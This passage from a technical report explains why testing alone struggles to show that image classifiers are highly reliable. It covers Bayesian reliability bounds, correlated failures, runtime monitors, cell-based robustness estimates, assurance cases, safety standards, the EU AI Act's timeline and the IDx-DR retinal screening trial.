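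Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that it will survive for another t₀. After 30,000 clean images, the chance of another 30,000 without a mistake is only 50%.

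Repairing faults during testing does little to change this, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the mean time to failure rose from 289 at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Reaching the second figure took nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching the first.

### Prior evidence, redundancy and monitors

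Engineers may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it, and a Bayesian calculation can include them. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who already believes that the median time to failure is b hours should raise that estimate to b + t₀ after t₀ hours of testing without a failure. If b is a million and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the estimate rises by 0.1%. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior belief, which needs strong evidence of its own.

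Past success with the same method is weak evidence that a new product will meet its reliability target. If a developer's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting its target. This may be too high for image classifiers, because networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unusual images.

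Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied what follows from an expert's partial belief. Suppose that an expert is 99% confident that a classifier's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 and says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, the classifier always fails in that remaining 1%, and the probability that it fails on its next use is

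0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00001

or about 1%. The expert's doubt contributes about 1,000 times as much as the claimed failure rate.

Another response is to use redundant classifiers, but this helps less if they make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If two classifiers each err on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both err on 0.01%. But suppose that 2% of images are hard, and each classifier independently gets half of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. Both then err on 0.5% of images, 50 times as many. The 66 ImageNet classifiers described earlier shared more than 600 mistakes on correctly labelled images.

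A runtime monitor, which rejects doubtful images, can also lower the failure rate. To get from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, it must catch 99% of the classifier's mistakes. To show this by the zero-failure rule, the tester needs about 300 mistakes, and the monitor must catch them all. A classifier that fails once in 10,000 uses needs about 3 million images to produce 300 mistakes, as many as it would take to test the combined system directly. The monitor may make the system much safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed unless the tester has a faster way to collect mistakes typical of actual use.

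### Adding up small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried to get more out of each labelled image by also testing the images around it. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the set of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the share of use, Op_i, that falls in each cell i, from a sample of operational data. These data need no labels.
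3. Sample inputs within each cell and estimate the share λ_i that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Add up the results: λ = Σ_i Op_i · λ_i

In the third step, the method counts wrong answers rather than changed ones, because a classifier can be robust without being accurate. One that always answers "dog", for example, is perfectly robust.

If a cell contains no labelled image, the method takes the classifier's most common answer there as the correct one. Here is an invented example with three cells:

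| Cell | Share of use | Estimated errors in cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird in sunlight | 70% | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Hummingbird in shade | 25% | 3% | 0.75% |
| Bee on a feeder, no labelled image | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

The total is about 1.0%. But suppose that in the last cell the classifier outputs "hummingbird" 98% of the time and "bee" 2% of the time. The method treats "hummingbird" as the true label and counts the correct "bee" outputs as errors. The cell's real error is 98%, which makes the true λ 5.8%. This step assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Classifiers commonly violate it by relying on shortcuts.

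The other assumptions become harder to defend for photographs. The team estimates a safe cell size from the smallest distance between differently labelled images in the existing data, but a new image could be even closer to one with a different label. The method treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, although real changes in lighting or viewpoint don't look like random noise. It also assumes that the available data represent actual use, but ImageNet has the same number of validation images for every class, however common the object is.

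The worst problem is the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of input values. The team used 62,500 cells (250 × 250) on a test problem with two input values, and photographs have far too many input values for this approach. For CIFAR-10, the team therefore used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to describe each picture with 16 numbers. It divided that smaller space into cells and tested the 23,000 with the largest share of use, which took nearly seven seconds per cell.

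The estimated failure rate on CIFAR-10 was 23.4%, compared with an ordinary test error of 8.5%. On handwritten digits, the estimated failure rate was 3.7% and the test error was 2.4%. The estimated failure rates have no confidence intervals. They could be higher because ordinary testing misses failures near the test images, but they could also reflect artificial variations that a camera would never produce.

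In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) replaced the search for the most common cells with a random sample of perturbation balls and a weighted average. The resulting measure of uncertainty covers the sampling of the balls, but not errors in the profile or in the estimate for each ball. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate on CIFAR-10 but raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%, so the two measures can rank classifiers differently.

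Formal proofs could in principle replace the sampling within a cell. The tester would count any unproved part of the cell as failures. In high dimensions, a partial proof would still leave almost the whole cell counted as failures. If a proof covers an ℓ∞ ball with 99.99% of the cell's radius, it covers 0.9999^150,528 of the volume, or about 0.00003%.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Dong and colleagues begin with the whole system, which in their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They list what could go wrong, such as a collision or a missed cable, and use a fault tree to work out which combinations of component failures would cause it. They might set the acceptable risk by comparing the system with a human operator or an existing system. They then use the fault tree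 to convert that risk into a target for the classifier.

Adding a second sensor can make the reliability target testable. Suppose that the vehicle may collide at most once in 10,000 missions, and that a collision requires both the classifier and the sonar to miss an obstacle. If the sonar misses 1% of obstacles, the classifier may fail on one mission in 100, a rate that about 300 missions without a classifier failure can support. Engineers can test the sonar separately, but only if it does not tend to miss the same obstacles as the classifier. Murky water affects a camera much more than a sonar, so independence is more plausible here than between two networks that receive the same image, but it still needs evidence.

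### Standards and law in late 2026

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measuring software reliability is possible in some cases but probably not practical in all, so standards are unlikely to demand it. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does recommend statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard strongly recommends it at the highest safety level, although another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

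Newer standards deal with machine learning or with the limits of sensors, but leave the numbers to the developer.

| Standard | Evidence it accepts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), on hazards in road vehicles that occur without a fault | analysis of conditions that trigger errors, tests in known scenarios, driving to find unknown ones | the acceptable risk and the amount of driving |
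| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles | an assurance argument based on safety requirements, data quality, tests and monitoring in use | the classifier's permitted error rate |
| ISO/IEC 24029 (part 1 in 2021, part 2 in 2023), on the robustness of neural networks | statistical, formal and empirical methods, with part 2 devoted to formal ones | the size of ε and the share of images that must pass |

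Aviation has numerical targets for whole systems, but its rules for machine learning are unfinished. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance built around "learning assurance", which means evidence that the data cover the conditions of use, that accuracy carries over to new data, and that the network's behaviour is stable. The applicant has to define the conditions of use, called the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that developers get no further guidance on defining them, although the definition determines which images count as representative.

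EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements in September. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December.

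For high-risk uses of AI in general, the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but gives no figures (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, separately from errors and faults, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the gap between these legal terms and those of machine-learning research, which the benchmarks and technical standards would have to close.

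Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Separate rules cover aircraft and machinery, and these must take the Act's requirements into account or reflect them.

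### A trial of a deployed classifier

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, using convolutional networks to find signs of damage. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to give a result without a specialist's review. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Of the 900 participants, 819 had results that the team could analyse, and experts using more detailed images found the disease in 198 of those.

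| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both results exceeded their goals, but the interval for sensitivity extends more than three points below 85%. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 4,300 patients with the disease. The system needs images of adequate quality, which it obtained for 96.1% of patients, so the accuracy figures don't cover everyone who might come to a clinic.

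The failure rate per use depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. At the trial's disease rate of 24%, a sensitivity of 87.2% means about three missed cases for every 100 people examined. If only 5% of patients have the disease, it means fewer than one. Both rates are far higher than aviation regulators allow for critical systems. They can be acceptable here because the disease usually develops slowly, patients can be examined again a year later, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination.
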